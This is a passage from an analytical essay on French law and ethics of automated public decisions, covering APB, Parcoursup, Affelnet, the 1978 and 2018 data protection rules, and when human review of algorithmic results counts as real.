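The way software displays its results can also influence what people do. The American program PredPol maps where it predicts crimes will happen. A square on the map stays red until the police patrol it, turns blue after their first visits and turns green once they have spent the calculated amount of time there. Officers can go elsewhere, but the map will then show an unfinished task. The program is also hard to prove wrong. If a patrol finds an offence, the prediction looks accurate, but if it finds none, the patrol may seem to have deterred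 one. Testing whether PredPol works would require comparing districts that use it with similar districts that do not.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute to a result. One company may collect the data for a learning system, another train it and a third sell it to the organisation that uses it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from messages that social media users sent it, and within 24 hours the company had to suspend it for racist and sexist remarks that its designers had not written.

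Demiaux and Si Abdallah admit that it is difficult to divide responsibility along such a chain, but they warn against making learning systems seem more mysterious than they are. They imagine a hospital that uses one to assign patients to wards and decide when they go home. Nobody may be able to explain why the system discharged a particular patient, but somebody decided whether it should aim for lasting recoveries, few readmissions or short stays, and how much each should count. With a rule-based system, the difficulty is finding out who made such choices, as the case of APB shows.

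### APB and its lottery

APB (*Admission Post-Bac*) matched applicants with places in higher education from 2009 until Parcoursup replaced it. In 2017 about 808,000 people registered, three-quarters of them in their last year of school, and could choose from 12,000 courses. The software saved a lot of work and applied the same rules to everyone. At the launch event, Roger-François Gauthier, a specialist in education policy, called the earlier system "mafia-like". Head teachers and inspectors had allocated places behind closed doors, using piles of recommendations. Gauthier added that APB didn't give everyone an equal chance, because some pupils were much better at planning their list of choices.

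On some oversubscribed courses, APB decided between candidates by drawing lots. When this became public, most of the criticism fell on the algorithm. Demiaux and Si Abdallah reply that the lottery was a political choice. The state could have let universities select their students or paid for enough places to meet demand. Both options would have been controversial, and the software's apparent impartiality made it easier to avoid debating them. The Montpellier participants had likewise seen the algorithm as a scapegoat that stood between the people who made the political choices and those who complained about them.

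Human control of individual cases would have done little for a candidate who lost the draw. An official who reopened the file would have found no mistake, since the software had done what the ministry wanted. The candidate objected to the rule itself, and only someone with the power to change it could have addressed that objection. But other candidates did need a person, because the rules ignored their unusual circumstances. The education ministry's mediator complained that families had nobody to contact, whether to find a solution or simply to be heard.

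The Law for a Digital Republic then gave the public access to the source code of administrative algorithms, and the government's open data team, Etalab, examined APB's. It found that the developers had recorded which instructions from the administration led to each change in the settings. The jurist Antoine Garapon had warned at the launch event that power might pass to a new "caste of scribes", the few people who understand the code. The records were reassuring because they showed that APB's programmers were carrying out other people's decisions.

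However, they had kept this record on their own initiative, and the public could not use it until the code was released. An organisation that wants to trace its decisions should make such records compulsory. The Montpellier group on admissions had another good suggestion: when an instruction is ambiguous, developers should make the client spell out what it wants and never interpret it themselves. A civil servant or minister would then have had to write down that some places would be allocated by lottery.

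### Loyalty and vigilance

Demiaux and Si Abdallah propose two founding principles, loyalty and vigilance. Loyalty began as an idea for online platforms. In 2014 the Conseil d'État recommended that platforms rank content in good faith and not divert the service to purposes unrelated to their users' interests. Platforms would have to choose relevant criteria and explain them to users without being asked.

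The CNIL report extends the principle of loyalty to all algorithms, including those that use no personal data, and to people's interests as citizens and members of groups. For example, software that helps doctors choose a treatment should not give much weight to keeping hospital beds full. The report uses "loyal algorithm" as shorthand for the loyalty of the people who design and use it. The English edition, *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018), generally translates *loyauté* as "fairness", which loses the suggestion that somebody owes something to somebody else.

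The wider version of the principle is harder to apply. A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street helps its users but disturbs the residents. Demiaux and Si Abdallah ask only that an algorithm's criteria should not conflict "too head-on" with certain major collective interests, and they do not settle who decides which interests those are. Because a designer can act in good faith and still produce a learning system that discriminates, they add that a loyal algorithm must not create or reinforce discrimination, even without its designers' knowledge. Loyalty then depends on results as well as intentions, so somebody has to keep checking the results.

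Vigilance means that everyone involved with a system questions it regularly and methodically. Demiaux and Si Abdallah give three reasons for it. Learning systems can change unpredictably as people use them, specialists tend to see only their own part of the work, and people trust computers too readily. In the 1970s, the Tricot commission, whose report led to the Data Protection Act of 1978, had already warned about this excessive trust.

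When everyone shares a duty, people can easily leave it to others. The report partly addresses this through its "engineering principles", one of which requires an organisation to state explicitly who is responsible for what when it puts a system into service. Another is intelligibility, which the authors prefer to full transparency because most people can't read source code, companies want to protect their secrets, and websites could manipulate a search engine if they knew exactly how it ranked them. The sociologist Dominique Cardon told the CNIL that people mainly need to understand what goes into an algorithm, what comes out and what it is for. The remaining principle is human intervention, on which the authors were ready to rethink the law.

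### Overseeing decisions in series

The 1978 Act banned basing decisions with legal effects on automated processing alone. Demiaux and Si Abdallah thought that wide exceptions had since greatly weakened the ban, and that society had grown more tolerant of automated decisions. For instance, the CNIL had rejected GAMIN, a project to identify children at risk, in 1981, and they doubted that it would still do so.

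The report on the debate also describes a practical difficulty. Organisations often automate a task to replace slow human work with something faster. If a person then has to re-examine every result properly, much of the benefit disappears, and the organisation may not automate at all. The report therefore discusses whether human intervention could be effective at another level. People with opposing views could debate a system's settings and its direct and indirect effects, and could examine series of decisions from time to time. The law would protect people's freedoms less as individuals and more as a group. How far to go would depend on the stakes and the balance of benefits and risks. In health care, according to the report, the stakes might justify keeping a person in every decision. The report presents all this as a line of thought, not as one of its six formal recommendations.

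APB gives a rough idea of the staff time human review would require. If officials had spent five minutes on each of the 808,000 candidates, they would have needed about 67,000 hours, or 500 people working for a month, and would have had no more time per case than Nevada's benefit referees. If one candidate in fifty had asked for a review and received an hour of an official's time, the reviews would have taken about 16,000 hours, roughly a quarter as many. Staff time is therefore a strong argument against routinely checking every case, but a much weaker one against giving everyone the right to ask for a human review. Demiaux and Si Abdallah do not clearly separate these two options. They mention the review on request that French law had introduced for credit decisions, but mainly as a sign of how far tolerance of automation had grown.

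Collective oversight would help individuals because some wrongs can't be seen in a single case. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the International Computer Science Institute tested Google's advertising with 17,000 artificial profiles and found that it showed women advertisements for lower-paid jobs than it showed men with similar qualifications. No woman could have complained about this, because she couldn't have known what men saw. A review of many decisions can find such a pattern and help people who would never have appealed. A debate about the settings could also have revealed APB's lottery before it affected anyone.

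But an individual would also lose a good deal. If nobody has to look at her file, nobody will notice a fact the system has left out, such as the back pay in Claire's housing benefit claim. A review "from time to time" may come too late to help her, and a system that treats most people well could pass it while treating her badly. She would also exchange a right she can use herself for a process that other people run. Demiaux and Si Abdallah want both sides of the argument to be heard, but they don't specify who would speak for the people affected, or whether the reviewers could change the settings or reopen old cases.

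The exchange therefore seems acceptable only if it replaces routine human sign-off and people keep the right to challenge a decision. It might then even improve protection, since reviewers who no longer have to confirm thousands of results could spend their time on contested cases and faulty rules.

### Six recommendations

The report on the debate turns its principles into six recommendations, often leaving open whether Parliament should impose a measure or organisations should adopt it voluntarily. The first is to train everyone involved. Schools would teach children the basics of algorithms, and engineers would study some social science. Doctors, recruiters and other professionals might need a kind of licence to use algorithms and AI in their work. The report also urges public bodies to use algorithms to find people who are missing out on benefits, not only to catch fraud.

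The report's next two recommendations concern the relationship between a system and its users. Organisations should explain how an algorithm works without waiting to be asked, and should name a team that people can easily contact. The report also mentions the idea of publishing the percentage of a project's budget spent on explaining the system to the public. Better screen design would let people explore a system for themselves. For example, APB's users could have tried out different lists of choices before submitting a final one, a suggestion that also came up in Montpellier. This would have been especially useful to pupils with nobody to advise them on tactics.

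The most ambitious recommendation was a national platform for auditing algorithms. A few regulators could already do such audits. In 2015 the financial markets authority relied on an analysis of a trading algorithm when it ruled on a case against the stock exchange operator Euronext Paris and the trading firm Virtu. Other regulators could not do audits themselves and were turning to the CNIL for help. The platform would have pooled the state's experts and equipment. Auditors could sometimes have worked without the source code, by checking past results or by submitting fictitious profiles and comparing the answers, as the researchers did with Google's advertisements. Either a public body of experts or state-approved private firms could have carried out the audits.

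The last two recommendations were to support research on ethical AI and to strengthen ethics within companies, for instance through ethics committees. The report does not specify how independent these committees should be or whether they should publish their minutes. A committee that depends on management and meets in private may find it hard to stop a profitable project.

### What happened next

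The CNIL presented the report in front of Cédric Villani, the member of parliament the prime minister had asked to examine France's AI strategy, and later said it had contributed to his work. AI for Humanity, the summary of Villani's conclusions, has similar themes. It calls for "ethics by design", under which engineers and business owners consider the social effects of what they make, and it traces many ethical problems to a lack of transparency.

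The CNIL also returned to discrimination, together with the Defender of Rights. Digital Watch's *CNIL published recommendations on algorithms and discrimination* lists the main measures the two institutions proposed: greater awareness among professionals, more transparency, and impact assessments to predict discriminatory effects. These continue the 2017 recommendations on training and intelligibility. They do not replace the national audit platform, because an organisation can carry out an impact assessment of its own system, whereas the platform was meant to give the state the means to test systems from outside.

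The public gave its views again in 2025, when Dialogue National IA, a coalition of companies, experts and public institutions, ran a consultation from June to October. It published the results in *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* The 33,922 participants submitted 1,025 proposals and cast 102,236 votes. One of the 12 most popular ideas, keeping control and decisions in human hands, combined 25 proposals that received on average 78 per cent of votes in favour and 11 per cent against. These proposals called for strict human control of automated decisions in areas such as justice, social services and recruitment, and for ways to supervise and contest those decisions.

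The 78 per cent is less impressive given that the organisers built the popular ideas from proposals that at least 70 per cent of voters had supported, so the average could not have been below 70 per cent. They built the controversial ideas from proposals with no more than 55 per cent support. One of these was to use AI to make public services more accessible, faster and cheaper, on which votes split 46 per cent to 36. The number of proposals behind each idea may better indicate what people were thinking about. Only training for all citizens and compulsory labels for AI-generated content drew on more proposals than human control did.

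The consultation reached almost a thousand times as many people as the Montpellier panel, but its participants reacted to short statements, while the panel spent a day learning and arguing. Neither group was asked whether they would give up a human review of their own case in return for better control of the whole system. The popular proposals of 2025 included both supervision and the means to contest a decision, which suggests that many participants would not want to choose between them.

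## When may a French public body let an algorithm decide alone?

A French public body may leave a decision about a person entirely to an algorithm if it tells the person, keeps control of the processing, has a human reconsider the case on appeal and uses no sensitive data. These conditions date from 2018. The law banned such decisions in 1978, and Parliament loosened the ban in stages.

### The ban of 1978

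The Data Protection Act of 1978 treated courts more strictly than everyone else. Under Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), administrative and private decisions that involved assessing human behaviour could not rest solely on an automated profile of the person, while court decisions of this kind could not rest even partly on one. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them.

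The Senate committee that examined the bill wanted to keep automation out of matters "where nuance, not to say delicacy, is often required", as quoted by the Defender of Rights. According to Demiaux and Si Abdallah, the Tricot commission had also warned that computers might lead to discrimination and exclusion.

The 1978 rule was originally worded more narrowly than the general ban on fully automated decisions described by both the Defender of Rights and Demiaux and Si Abdallah. It would have stopped an employer from rejecting an applicant only because a computer rated her unreliable, but it did not obviously stop a computer from working out her income tax, which requires no assessment of her behaviour.

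The Act also required public bodies to seek the CNIL's opinion before they set up a system that processed personal data. The government could override an unfavourable opinion only by a decree approved by the Conseil d'État. The consultation requirement let the CNIL examine a system as a whole, and in 1981 it used that power against a system in which a human made every decision.

### Why the CNIL rejected GAMIN

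GAMIN was a health ministry system for picking out young children who might need extra medical or social attention. It had been running since 1973 in 34 départements, where 60 per cent of France's young children lived. Doctors filled in a health certificate when a child was eight days, nine months and two years old. A computer checked the certificates against about 170 medical and social risk factors and printed a sheet for each child it classed as a priority. A doctor in the local child health service then decided what to do.

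According to the CNIL's *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982), GAMIN did not break the ban in Article 2 because the sheet, even if it counted as a profile, was only one element in the doctor's decision. The CNIL rejected the system because it objected to the automated selection itself. It had reservations under Article 3 and under Article 1, which requires computing to serve every citizen without harming human identity, rights, privacy or freedoms.

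Many practitioners thought the model uncertain, and the risk criteria varied from place to place because there was no agreement on them. The criteria included both facts and the impressions of the doctor who filled in the certificate, and the computer combined these to generate more criteria. Some certificates were incomplete, and processing could take so long that local teams had to decide before the sheet arrived.

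Demiaux and Si Abdallah write that the CNIL rejected even the ministry's guarantees of effective human intervention. The CNIL's own account suggests that it accepted the doctor's role but did not think this made up for a poor method of selection. That seems right, because a doctor can ignore a sheet that looks mistaken but gets no sheet for a child the computer missed. The CNIL did allow the ministry to keep using GAMIN for anonymous statistics.

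The evidence is mixed on Demiaux and Si Abdallah's suspicion that the CNIL would no longer reject such a system. In 2011 the CNIL adopted a standard authorisation for local councils' files on children in danger, as the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP) recorded in *Décision de la CNIL concernant la protection de l'enfance* (2011). The law firm Lexing reports that councils using this authorisation may not use the files to preselect categories of children. But family benefit offices have used an algorithm since the 2010s to choose which claimants to check. It gives every claimant a monthly risk score, according to a legal brief against the practice on the website of ANAS, a social workers' association. As with GAMIN, people carry out the checks, but a computer helps decide who is checked.

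### Review on request and the duty to explain

A 2004 amendment allowed human review to take place after the decision and only on request, as in credit scoring. Applicants also had to ask for the information they needed to understand and contest the logic of the processing.

The Law for a Digital Republic of 2016 shifted some of this burden to public bodies. Its duties cover algorithms that use no personal data, and they benefit companies and associations as well as individuals. Etalab's *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2019), which it commissioned, describes four of them:

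- A public body must state on the decision that it used an algorithm.
- If the person asks, it must explain in intelligible form which data it used and where they came from, how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, how it weighted each parameter and what operations it carried out.
- If it has at least 50 full-time staff, it must publish the rules of its main algorithms.
- It must release the source code on request.

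The Etalab report traces these duties to the controversy over APB. Besides using a lottery, the admissions software allocated places with no human involvement, which the law then prohibited. The CNIL issued a formal notice, and the ministry abolished APB less than a year before the GDPR allowed national parliaments to authorise fully automated decisions. Under its replacement, Parcoursup, universities rank the applicants themselves, often with local algorithms. The secrecy of these algorithms is the subject of the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020).

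### The reform of 2018

The government wanted public services to be able to automate more decisions. In its impact study, which the Defender of Rights quotes, it argued that human intervention "does not always appear to be necessary" to protect people's rights, and gave the calculation of income tax and the fight against fraud as examples. It said the ban held back services that make very large numbers of decisions under precise rules and could serve the public better by making them quickly.

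The argument is much stronger for tax than for fraud. Parliament has already settled how to turn a household's income into a tax bill, so an official who repeated the calculation would add little. A finding of fraud usually requires someone to judge whether a person meant to deceive, which is close to the assessment of behaviour that worried the Senate in 1977.

The law of 20 June 2018 kept the ban as the general rule but made an exception for individual administrative decisions. The exception, now in Article 47 of the Data Protection Act, does not cover decisions in criminal law enforcement. The Defender of Rights found the same rules in force in October 2024, with four safeguards.

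**Notice and explanation.** The 2016 duties of notice and explanation apply, and since 1 July 2020 a fully automated decision that does not mention the algorithm is void. The effect of this omission is less certain for partially automated decisions, because under a 2011 Conseil d'État ruling a procedural fault makes a decision unlawful only if the fault deprived the person of a safeguard or may have influenced the result.

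Public bodies were slow to comply. More than four years after the 2016 law, a member of parliament complained in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale that family benefit decisions still carried no notice, and she asked whether those decisions were valid. Part of the difficulty is that officials don't always know what counts as an algorithm, so they may not realise that their office has one to announce. Asked for a definition for the Etalab report, one staff member answered "a mathematical formula" and another a "moulinette", a kitchen mill, for processing data.

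Article 47 requires the public body to master the processing, and any later changes to it, well enough to explain it. This duty has the most important consequences for learning systems.

**Human intervention on appeal.** If a person challenges the decision within the administration, the administration must not rely on the algorithm alone to answer. In Claire's housing benefit case, a caseworker would have to look at something else, such as the payslip that shows her arrears, rather than just run the program again and send her the same refusal.

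**A fully automated decision may not use sensitive data**, which includes genetic, biometric and health data, data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveal their ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership. The rule aims to prevent discrimination, but the Defender of Rights points out that it does not cover gender, family status, poverty or place of residence, although discrimination law protects people on all these grounds. For example, the rule would not have prevented the bias in a system that Austria's employment agency developed in 2019 to score jobseekers on their chances of finding work. The system lowered women's scores, and lowered them further for mothers, but did not lower men's scores for being fathers.

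The safeguard can also cover data that reveal a protected fact only indirectly, because the EU's Court of Justice has tended to count such data as sensitive. For instance, if a benefit form asks about a disabled child, the answer may be health data, and the office may need a person to make the decision.

### What the Constitutional Council added

A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council to strike down the exception before the law took effect. They argued that an administration that relies on an algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. Their stronger objection was that an administration using a system that revises its own rules might not know which rules it had applied, and nobody could publish those rules in advance. They said it would also have given software the power to make regulations, which the Constitution gives mainly to the prime minister.

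The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the exception in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but only by reading it strictly. It replied that the law merely lets a public body use an algorithm to assess a person's situation, under rules and criteria the body has defined in advance. The body still needs a legal basis for its decision and may apply only the law in force, so it has given up no regulatory power.

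The Council then drew two limits from the safeguards. One is that a body may not let an algorithm decide alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming a secret or interest that the administrative code protects. This limit makes the government's fraud example harder to carry out, because an office that has to hide its criteria from fraudsters will need a person to make the decision.

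The other limit comes from the duty of control. A body that must explain in detail how it treated someone has to know how its algorithm was working at the time. The Council concluded that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the body responsible.

### Frozen, retrained and language-based systems

The limit in the Council's ruling concerns systems that change their rules without validation. Many learning systems stop changing once their training is over, so the Etalab report's description of the limit, which uses the words "self-learning algorithm", could wrongly suggest that no learning system may decide alone.

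Freezing a system satisfies the ban on self-revision but does not by itself satisfy the duty to explain. Suppose the housing benefit office trains a system on 50,000 past claims and then freezes it. The result might be a table that gives 12 points for a steady wage, takes away 8 for any month above the income limit and awards the benefit at 10 points. Claire scores 4. If the office shows her the table, she can see that she lost the benefit because of her March pay, and she can reply that it was arrears. If the result is instead a neural network with 50 million numerical weights, it is just as frozen, but she could not learn from a list of the weights why she was refused.

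The office arguably "defined" the points table in advance by adopting it, even though the system derived it from data. The Council accepted that a body may use self-revising algorithms if it controls and validates the changes, which would make little sense if a body could never adopt rules it had not written itself.

The requirement to apply only the law in force is probably a bigger obstacle. If housing benefit legally depends on income, rent and family size, the office may not refuse Claire because people in her street have often lost their entitlement, even if that predicts the outcome well. A learning system finds such patterns whether or not they are legal criteria. It is poorly suited to benefits with fixed criteria, which an ordinary program can apply directly, and better suited to decisions where the public body has some legal discretion.

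If the office retrains its system every month, each new version may contain different rules, so the office has to validate each one before using it. The ruling does not specify what validation involves. A manager who signs a form every month without looking at the changes would hardly be in control, and neither would an office whose software automatically installs any new version that passes an accuracy test. A more convincing method would be to run the old and new versions on last month's claims and have staff study the cases where the results differ. If 2 per cent of 20,000 claims come out differently, staff would have 400 files to study, which is enough to show what has changed. The office would also need to keep the old versions so that, if Claire asks in June about a refusal in March, it can explain the rules that applied in March.

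A system built on a language model, which produces text by predicting likely words, has more difficulty meeting these conditions. If the model is frozen, the ban on self-revision need not apply, but the public body does not control changes to a model that a supplier runs and can replace overnight. The body must also explain the parameters and operations behind a decision, and nobody can yet do this in detail for a large language model. The model can write a plausible explanation of its answer, but that explanation is another prediction and may not describe how the model reached the answer. The system also risks processing sensitive data, because a claimant who writes a letter about her situation may well mention an illness.

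For these reasons, a French public body would find it very difficult to justify letting a language model grant or refuse a benefit alone. It can more easily use one to help staff. In 2024, only officials could use the state's own system, Albert, which the Defender of Rights described that year as a tool for finding rules, writing summaries and answering enquiries. If an office used a language model only to read payslips and passed the figures to an ordinary program, the final calculation would be easy to explain. But a misread payslip could still decide the case if nobody checked the figures, so the office would have to control that step too.

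### The stricter rule for courts

The 2018 exception applies only to administrative decisions. The 1978 rule still governs court decisions that assess a person's behaviour, so a court may not base such a decision even partly on an automated profile. A French judge therefore could not rely on a risk score in the way the court in *Loomis* allowed, no matter how many other reasons the judge gave.

During the 2018 reform, the Senate's rapporteur, Joissains (2018), tried to widen the rule in *Amendement n° COM-60* so that no court decision could be based on profiling. The Senate's law committee adopted the amendment, but the law in force still limits the rule to decisions that assess behaviour. A court may therefore use a program to calculate the interest on an unpaid debt, because this does not involve judging the debtor's character.

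The rule is difficult to enforce because it restricts what judges may base a decision on, but not what they may read. A judge who has seen that a defendant scored nine out of ten for dangerousness may be influenced by the score without ever mentioning it. Keeping such scores out of the case file would be more reliable than asking judges to disregard them.

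## When does a person's part in a decision count as real?

A public body that gives an official a real part in a decision is exempt from some of the 2018 safeguards, including the ban on fully automated decisions that use sensitive data. Public bodies therefore have a reason to describe their decisions as human, and the Defender of Rights devoted much of the 2024 report to whether such descriptions are true. Under the report's test, the official must take a "positive, specific and meaningful action" that can change the result, and must have the authority and competence to do so. By this test, France may be automating many decisions about school and university places that the law reserves for people.

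### What the official has to do

An official can meet the test by doing the same task as the algorithm. In Claire's housing benefit case, an official would work out her regular income from the payslips, compare the answer with the program's figure and decide which to use. The gap between the two figures would lead the official to the back pay. If an official always confirms the output without checking it, their involvement is only what European data protection authorities call a "token gesture".

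The Defender of Rights found other examples in the CNIL's decisions. In a 2016 case, officials examined files individually to rule out mistaken identity, and gathered more information where necessary. A 2023 case concerned software for monitoring online exams that could only alert an invigilator to possible abnormalities. A person had to check before confirming any suspicion of cheating. In both cases, the person had the specific task of checking whether the system had picked the right person or flagged a real problem.

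Authority means that the organisation recognises the official's power to act. Competence means that the official has the knowledge and practical means to carry out the review. Liane Huttner and others object that someone can have both and still play no part in a decision. For example, a head of department may be entitled to change any decision and able to read any file, but never open one.

The legal scholar Winston Maxwell, whose 2022 thesis the Defender of Rights draws on, therefore adds two conditions. Reviewers must know how the system works and what its limits are, including which rules its designers used and when. They must also deliberate about the case by thinking critically about how the system reached its result and asking whether the case is unusual compared with the data behind the system. Claire's official would need to know that the program treats every month's pay as typical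 and notice that her March pay was unusual. An official who noticed the word "arrears" but didn't know about the program's assumption might think the program had already accounted for the arrears.

Deliberation is the hardest condition to verify because it leaves little trace. In 2014 the Conseil d'État warned about decision-support systems that are "almost always followed and dictate the decision", so that people only appear to take part. In a 2022 study it called the rate at which people approve a machine's results one of the main signs of automation bias. The Defender of Rights agrees that a 100 per cent approval rate raises serious doubts, but considers statistics insufficient unless the conditions in which people decide are also examined.

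An approval rate alone can't show whether an official is checking a system's results properly. Suppose the system gets 10 files in 1,000 wrong. An official who finds every error will approve 99 per cent of the results, while one who never opens a file will approve 100 per cent. A third official, who rejects ten files at random, will also approve 99 per cent but will probably miss all the errors. The rate is a useful warning, but an auditor also has to see which results people changed, and why.

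### How universities rank applicants

Under Parcoursup, which replaced APB in 2018, applicants enter their choices on a national platform and each course ranks its applicants. For oversubscribed courses that are in principle open to everyone with the baccalaureate, such as law, an admissions board proposes the ranking and the head of the institution decides. After adjustments to the ranking, such as a minimum share of pupils on grants, a national algorithm sends out offers in the resulting order.

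Many boards use a spreadsheet supplied by the ministry. Parcoursup's ethics and scientific committee, which the Conseil constitutionnel quotes in its commentary on the 2020 case, reported that half of all courses used it in 2019. Each row is an applicant. Some columns hold school and exam marks, which the course weights, and others hold the assessment by the applicant's teachers. The board must also enter its own mark in a separate column after examining the file, and it can change marks by hand if it leaves a short comment. The committee objected to the term "local algorithms" because boards have used spreadsheets for as long as spreadsheets have existed, but a tool's age doesn't determine how much of the decision is automated.

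How much the board's own mark matters depends on its weight and on how the board uses it. Suppose a course gives school marks a weight of 70 per cent, the teachers' assessment 20 per cent and the board's mark 10 per cent, with each marked out of 20. Applicant A has 13 for school marks and B has 14, and both have 14 from their teachers. Before the board reads anything, A has 11.9 points and B has 12.6. If the board gives A 18 and B 10, A overtakes B by 13.7 to 13.6, so the board's reading has changed the result. If the board saves time by giving everybody 10, it has filled in the compulsory column, but the order is still the one the spreadsheet calculated from the other two marks.

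### Why the Constitutional Council found a human decision

The students' union UNEF asked several universities for their ranking algorithms. The universities refused, citing a law that protects the secrecy of admissions boards' deliberations. The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld the law with one condition. One reason was that the procedure "is not fully automated". Courses do not have to use an algorithm, and those that do may not base a decision on it alone. The board and then the head of the institution must assess the applicant's merits.

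This finding concerns what the law requires of boards, so it can be correct even if some boards break the rule. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary, the judges based it on the general scheme of the law, especially its reference to the "deliberations" of teaching teams. They did not investigate how many files anyone reads.

The supposed human role also limited what applicants could find out. The judges counted it among the guarantees that made it acceptable to keep the algorithms secret. In 2021, the ministry likewise told universities in guidance that, because the decisions were not fully automated, the GDPR did not require them to tell applicants about the algorithm's logic. Applicants thus received less information because a person was supposed to examine their files, and this made it harder to check whether anyone had.

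The Constitutional Council's condition partly corrects this by requiring every institution to publish, after each admissions round, the criteria it used and, where relevant, the extent to which it used algorithms. UNEF had wanted more. In AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020), an interview before the ruling, UNEF's lawyer Paul Mathonnet called the secrecy argument a decoy, because defining an algorithm is not part of deliberating about applicants. Yet he accepted that a board could lawfully use an algorithm for a first ranking if it then looked at every application. The two sides therefore agreed on the legal test, but whether boards have time to meet it remains a practical question.

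### Fourteen thousand files in a month

In 2018 Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne received 14,777 applications for its law degree alone. Paris 2 Panthéon-Assas received 13,084 and Paris Descartes 9,841. Boards have about a month after receiving the files to submit their ranking.

Suppose the month contains 22 working days of seven hours, or 154 hours. One reader at Paris 1 who did nothing else would have just over 37 seconds for each file, which is hardly enough to open the documents. Ten readers who divided the files would have a little over six minutes for each, if none of them taught a class or attended a meeting and nobody read a file twice. Six minutes may be enough to look through the marks and the teachers' comments and notice something odd.

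Boards can cope by reading only some of the files. Senator Jacques Grosperrin told a Senate committee in 2019 that a board at Paris Descartes had first ranked applications automatically, then looked at about 600 from its own area and the first 100 from elsewhere. On a course with 9,841 applications, 700 files would be about 7 per cent. He concluded that the applicants whom the automatic ranking had screened out had received no human attention.

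A board can sensibly spend its time on the applicants whose place is in doubt, but this produces two kinds of decision within one ranking. If the law should classify each use of an algorithm separately, as Huttner argues, the decision is partially automated for applicants whose files the board reads and fully automated for those whose files it never opens, even though the board approved the list that includes them all.

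The evidence about actual practice is incomplete. Some applicants had complained that popular courses sorted thousands of files automatically, sometimes with no personal examination. The ombudsman investigated but had found no fully automated procedures, according to AEF info's *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information* (2019). The Conseil constitutionnel records that in February 2020 the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, found that boards were increasingly automating their work. The audit court added that courses' published expectations did not always match the settings they finally used. By 2024 the Defender of Rights saw a "considerable discrepancy between the law and the practices", although the report blames a partly impossible task, not the board members.

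Large boards receive so many applications that they are very unlikely to study every file with care, but that doesn't establish how many files they leave unopened. Courses that use the ministry's spreadsheet could produce better evidence by counting the comments that boards must leave when they change a mark by hand, and by publishing how widely the boards' own marks varied.

### The pupil with no marks

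Affelnet allocates places in general and vocational lycées to hundreds of thousands of pupils each year. It scores each of a pupil's choices, mainly on the pupil's school results and the family's ranking of the school, and takes account of the places available. By law, the regional director of education allocates the places with the help of a committee. The algorithm is only supposed to make their work easier.

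In 2021 the system rejected every choice one girl had made. Her marks were good, so her astonished parents asked for the information behind the decision, which showed 0.000 points for school assessments. The education authority discovered and corrected its error only after that.

The authority explained that a zero could mean that a pupil had been absent or exempt. The Defender of Rights replied that this was so rare that somebody should have checked the reason before deciding. The authority also gave no information about what the committee had done or what opinions its members had expressed. In a June 2023 decision, the Defender of Rights concluded that the allocation had been entirely automatic.

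The conclusion is convincing because a committee member only had to compare the zero with the girl's school report, without weighing her character or second-guessing a prediction. Anyone who looked at the sheet and let it pass would have failed Maxwell's second condition, since a pupil with good marks and no points is about as unusual a case as the system could produce.

The Defender of Rights goes further and suspects that Affelnet may automate decisions "on a massive scale, at least for some pupils". This is plausible, because an office that overlooks such an obvious anomaly probably isn't studying the ordinary files. But the published account covers one pupil's case and the authority's failure to show what its committee did. Establishing the scale would require a full year of the committees' records, including how many allocations they questioned and how many they changed.

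### When officials look for more evidence

The Constitutional Council took a more favourable view of human checks in a tax case of December 2019. Parliament had allowed the authorities to use automated tools to collect and analyse online material to detect fraud. According to the Defender of Rights, the Council held that officials did not base their decisions on the results alone, because they also had to corroborate the results and add to them. The Council regarded this work as an individual assessment of the person's situation.

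For instance, if a program found photographs that suggested an undeclared holiday home, an official might check the property register and discover that the taxpayer was renting it. The official would then have a reason to drop the case, based on a fact the program lacked. The Affelnet committee could have used a school report in the same way. As in the Parcoursup case, however, the Council was judging the procedure laid down by law. A tax office that skipped the checks would not meet the test just because the law provides for them.

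Even when people check the final decision well, an earlier step may be left to a machine, as with the family benefit offices' risk scores. The Defender of Rights asks what should happen if a fully automated stage plays a decisive role in the final decision, a question made more pressing by the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. A group of associations has raised a similar question before the Conseil d'État. In the brief published by ANAS, they challenge the national fund's September 2024 refusal to abandon its score, arguing in part that the score breaches the ban on automated individual decisions.

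The associations' concern is reasonable, because an inspection can be a burden even if the inspector finds nothing wrong. An official who checks the facts about a claimant can prevent a false accusation of fraud, but that check does not explain why the office chose to inspect her rather than her neighbour.

### Can a person stand apart from the tool?

The test for real intervention assumes that an official can consider a machine's result and then freely accept or reject it. Huttner criticises this as a "techno-neutral" view, which treats technology as a mere instrument of human will. The Defender of Rights takes up this criticism, citing two philosophers. Günther Anders argued in 1956 that we cannot simply use instruments as we like, because their structure settles in advance much of how we will act. Jacques Ellul wrote in 1977 that modern people live "with and among" technologies and cannot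 act on them with complete independence.

The alternative view, which the report calls "techno-structural", requires examining how a tool directs the person who uses it. The Defender of Rights names three ways this may happen. An official who sees the output first may struggle to get past that first impression, which psychologists call anchoring. The official may also be influenced by automation bias. Finally, the rules on blame may make it safer to agree with the tool. Maxwell expects people to follow recommendations too often if they only have to justify rejecting them, since a mistake made by following the machine will look less negligent than one made by overruling it. However, the report notes that the liability of French public officials in such cases is unclear.

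The philosophical argument is persuasive in its more modest claim that a formal power to disagree is little evidence that people will use it. Its broader claim, that technology always governs its users, goes further than the problem requires and would make the tax officials' checks count for no more than pressing a button. An official who works out Claire's income before seeing the program's figure is better placed to disagree than one who starts with the word "refuse" on the screen, although both have the same legal powers. A test of human intervention should therefore cover the order of the work, the time available and what happens to people who disagree.

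### Two ways to draw the line

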